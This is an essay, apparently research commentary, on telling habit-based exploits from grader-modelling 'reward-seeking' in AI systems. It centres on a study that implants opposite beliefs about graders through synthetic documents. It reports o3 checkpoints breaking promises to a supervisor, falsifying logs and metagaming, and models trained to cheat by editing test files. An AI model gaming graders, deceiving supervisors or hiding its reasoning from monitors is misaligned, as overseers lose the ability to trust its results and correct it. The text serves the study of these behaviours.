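When a system exploits something its designers overlooked, training may have reinforced a correlation that nobody noticed, or the system may represent the process that grades it and do whatever it predicts that process will reward. The exploit alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Only the second implies that the learner's model includes something the designers' model left out.

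Two lamp learners could both press late every time for different reasons. One learned to do so by trial and error and knows nothing about the circuit. The other has worked out that the circuit reads the buttons after the flash. Their scores are identical, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them play. If both can read, and a notice announces a new circuit that reads the buttons before the flash, the second learner switches to early presses at once, while the first keeps pressing late until its falling score trains it out of the habit. Telling them apart therefore requires changing what the learner believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

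### A correlation in chest scans

The networks that recognised the hospital instead of the disease found their exploit by accident. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied them in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

Such a shortcut can work well on the training data. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 1% of the second's. A network that flags every scan from the first hospital catches 300 of the 310 cases and correctly clears 990 of the 1,690 other patients. This rule uses only the hospital a scan came from, so it is useless at a third hospital.

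These networks received only images and had no information about the scoring, so a model of the grader can't explain what they did.

### How the goblins spread

The goblin habit in ChatGPT is harder to classify, because a language model is trained on text about graders and could in principle reason about its own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the word clustered in one optional personality, Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

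The reward model behind the habit tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over to answers given without the instructions, and grew when the model's own answers became examples for later training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

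I read this spread as evidence for the first route. A model that used creature words because it expected the Nerdy reward would have had no reason to use them where that reward didn't apply. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model could have been wrong about where the reward applied, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe any test of what the model believed.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

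*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests the second route directly. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment.

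Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may have no notion of a grader. The same is true of the simulated boat that circled for bonuses. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

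### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

In that example, the model wrote down its motive. Reading such reasoning is the obvious way to look for a model of the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, did this for a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They counted reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside the scenario's story, which they call metagaming. It increased in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

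But the model's reasoning poorly predicted its actions. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Over training, it considered more and more ideas about what the test might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The model's written reasoning about graders can also largely disappear. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this stretch to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether safety training gave the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it to stop writing about graders.

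Højmark and colleagues also found a mismatch between how often a model wrote about the grader and how often it took actions aimed at it. In their tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints (versions of the model saved partway through training) wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader.

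Researchers can instead look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the representation has real effects, though they may be modest. Anthropic's report, which a commenter quotes under the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, describes them as mostly superficial changes in style and presentation.

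### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that present a false claim as fact. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model responding to it, so the model being trained has no behaviour to imitate.

The first version of the experiment, which gave a model one belief at a time, failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law requiring list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. It would mostly have written them whichever party the documents named.

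The final version therefore puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f, while another party D prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G\text{ prefers }f,\;D\text{ opposes it})-R(G\text{ opposes }f,\;D\text{ prefers it})$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if the model follows neither the grader nor D, and negative if it follows D. Because both copies read the same amount about comprehensions, a general increase in the use of comprehensions cancels out.

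The opposing party was the community of people who use language models for coding, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, the invented European law. The features were three neutral choices of coding style: comprehensions or ordinary loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each party.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please. But on three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The gaps did move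 toward the users relative to the original model, so a change in the gap seems more trustworthy than its absolute size.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that test their work. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating one.

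These figures measure how much a harmless choice of style depends on what the model believes about its grader, not how often the models cheat. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. Training on exploits seems to have made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to graders in general.

Højmark and colleagues use this result somewhat circularly. They treat the larger gap both as a sign that the method works, because cheating models should be reward-seekers, and as a sign that training to cheat increases reward-seeking. The three models trained to please known parties give the method some support that doesn't depend on the cheating models.

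The extra training may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Afterward, the cheating gpt-oss-120b edited test files no more often than the ordinary version (2% for each), but it still got an impossible test to pass more often (39% of the time, compared with 16%).

### Checkpoints from the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues also measured four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. All four came before the safety training that OpenAI's released o3 went through. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and averaged the results over 14 coding tests.

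The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the first checkpoint to the last against all three opponents, and the estimated probability of an increase was above 99.9% in each case. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more obedient to any authority it read about. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but the gap between grader and users probably shrank on a test that combines coding with ethical dilemmas.

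The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model needs a forbidden tool to finish a coding task and can get access only by promising a supervisor not to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
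|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

At the late checkpoint, the model that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, close to the rate before it had read any documents. That belief therefore barely changed the rate, while the opposite belief nearly stopped the promise-breaking. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The same pattern appeared in the test about falsifying logs.

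### Sensitivity without a lasting goal

A model can respond to a grader without having approval as a lasting goal. The gap doesn't show whether the model values a high score for its own sake, seeks one to keep some other goal from being changed, or follows a rule of thumb that it learned in coding tasks and uses only there.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their definition deliberately covers seeking approval either as an end or as a means, because the two look alike while a grader is present. They argue that both are dangerous, since neither gives the model a reason to behave well when the grader is absent or mistaken.

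I think that justifies concern about the behaviour, but it doesn't establish a goal. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and none followed a model over a long period to see whether it kept seeking approval. But the narrower claim, that the learner has a model of its grader, doesn't require a lasting goal. If an answer changes with what the learner believes its grader wants, the learner has some representation of what the grader wants, even if it uses that representation only once.

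### Better memory as a rival explanation

The later checkpoints might also have been better at recalling the documents when they were relevant. Every checkpoint remembered the grader's preferences well when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often during the tasks. Among the samples with the longest reasoning on ten of the coding tests, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

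Højmark and colleagues agree that this explains part of the increase. They repeated the analysis using only samples whose written reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten tests, and none on several. It also relies on written reasoning, which the researchers consider an unreliable guide.

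When the o3 checkpoints did mention the documents, they wrote almost entirely about the grader. In many cases the model may never have thought of the users' wishes, rather than weighing and rejecting them. The team's other experiments suggest that this kind of forgetting results partly from preference. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly named what the European law favors only 27% of the time after training on documents about both parties, but 100% of the time after training on the documents about the law alone. Even so, "the model sides with the grader against its users" is a stronger description than most of the coding results support.

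A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the conflict in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the margin didn't consistently grow from early to late. Højmark and colleagues reject this version as a way to compare checkpoints, because a capable model may recognise the stated conflict as a test and because the results depended on where in the prompt it appeared. Those are good reasons. They also count the absence of the expected increase against the prompts, which is a weaker reason because the experiment was supposed to find out whether there was an increase.

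### How firmly the beliefs take hold

The method depends on the model believing the documents. *Believe it or not*, a 2025 paper by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, found that beliefs implanted this way survive hostile questioning and affect related tasks. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on such documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward hack.

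Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 of their samples for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake, checked the flagged samples by hand, and confirmed one case. The search could catch only suspicions that the model wrote down.

Shallow beliefs would normally make the gap smaller, so they can't easily explain why it grew. They could if the claims about graders were more believable to the late checkpoint than those about users or leadership. But the late checkpoint rated the documents about every party as slightly less realistic than the early checkpoint did, by about 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect the effect of training on it.

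A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor set of documents. In the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers also expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which would be better at detecting claims that conflict with what they have already learned.

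### Testing a particular exploit

The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the study doesn't show that any model discovered a real flaw in its grader. The same approach could test that. Suppose a model special-cases a test in 40% of its answers. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which graders now catch and penalise this, and another on documents in which graders still reward it. If the first copy's rate fell to 5% and the second's stayed at 40%, the exploit would depend on a belief about the grader. If both stayed at 40%, it would look more like a habit, provided that the documents had changed the model's beliefs.

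To test this on the goblin case, researchers could tell one copy of the model that the Nerdy reward now penalises creature words. If the model mentions goblins out of habit, it should keep doing so.

### What the results show about scale

Comparing the o3 checkpoints comes closer to isolating an effect of compute than comparing released models does, because the checkpoints share the same pretraining and differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had. But they come from one run of one model, and any change in the mix of tasks during training would also contribute to the differences between them. The study doesn't vary model size, pretraining or running time.

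The same trend is plausible elsewhere. Editing test files raises the score only on tasks that have them, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise it on almost any task. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on many kinds of task should therefore favour the second strategy.

More reward-seeking does not necessarily lead to more exploits. Over the same stretch of o3's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments. A model that can predict what its grader will reward will often get the reward by doing the task properly. Reward-seeking changes its behavior only when the grader rewards something other than what the designers want.

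The results also don't show that reinforcement learning added graders to the model's hypothesis class. Pretraining text is full of exams, unit tests and evaluators, and the early checkpoint already responded to beliefs about its grader. A commenter on the forum post suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens concepts the model already has, which fits the data at least as well. Measuring the base model in the same way would help show how much of the sensitivity predated reinforcement learning.
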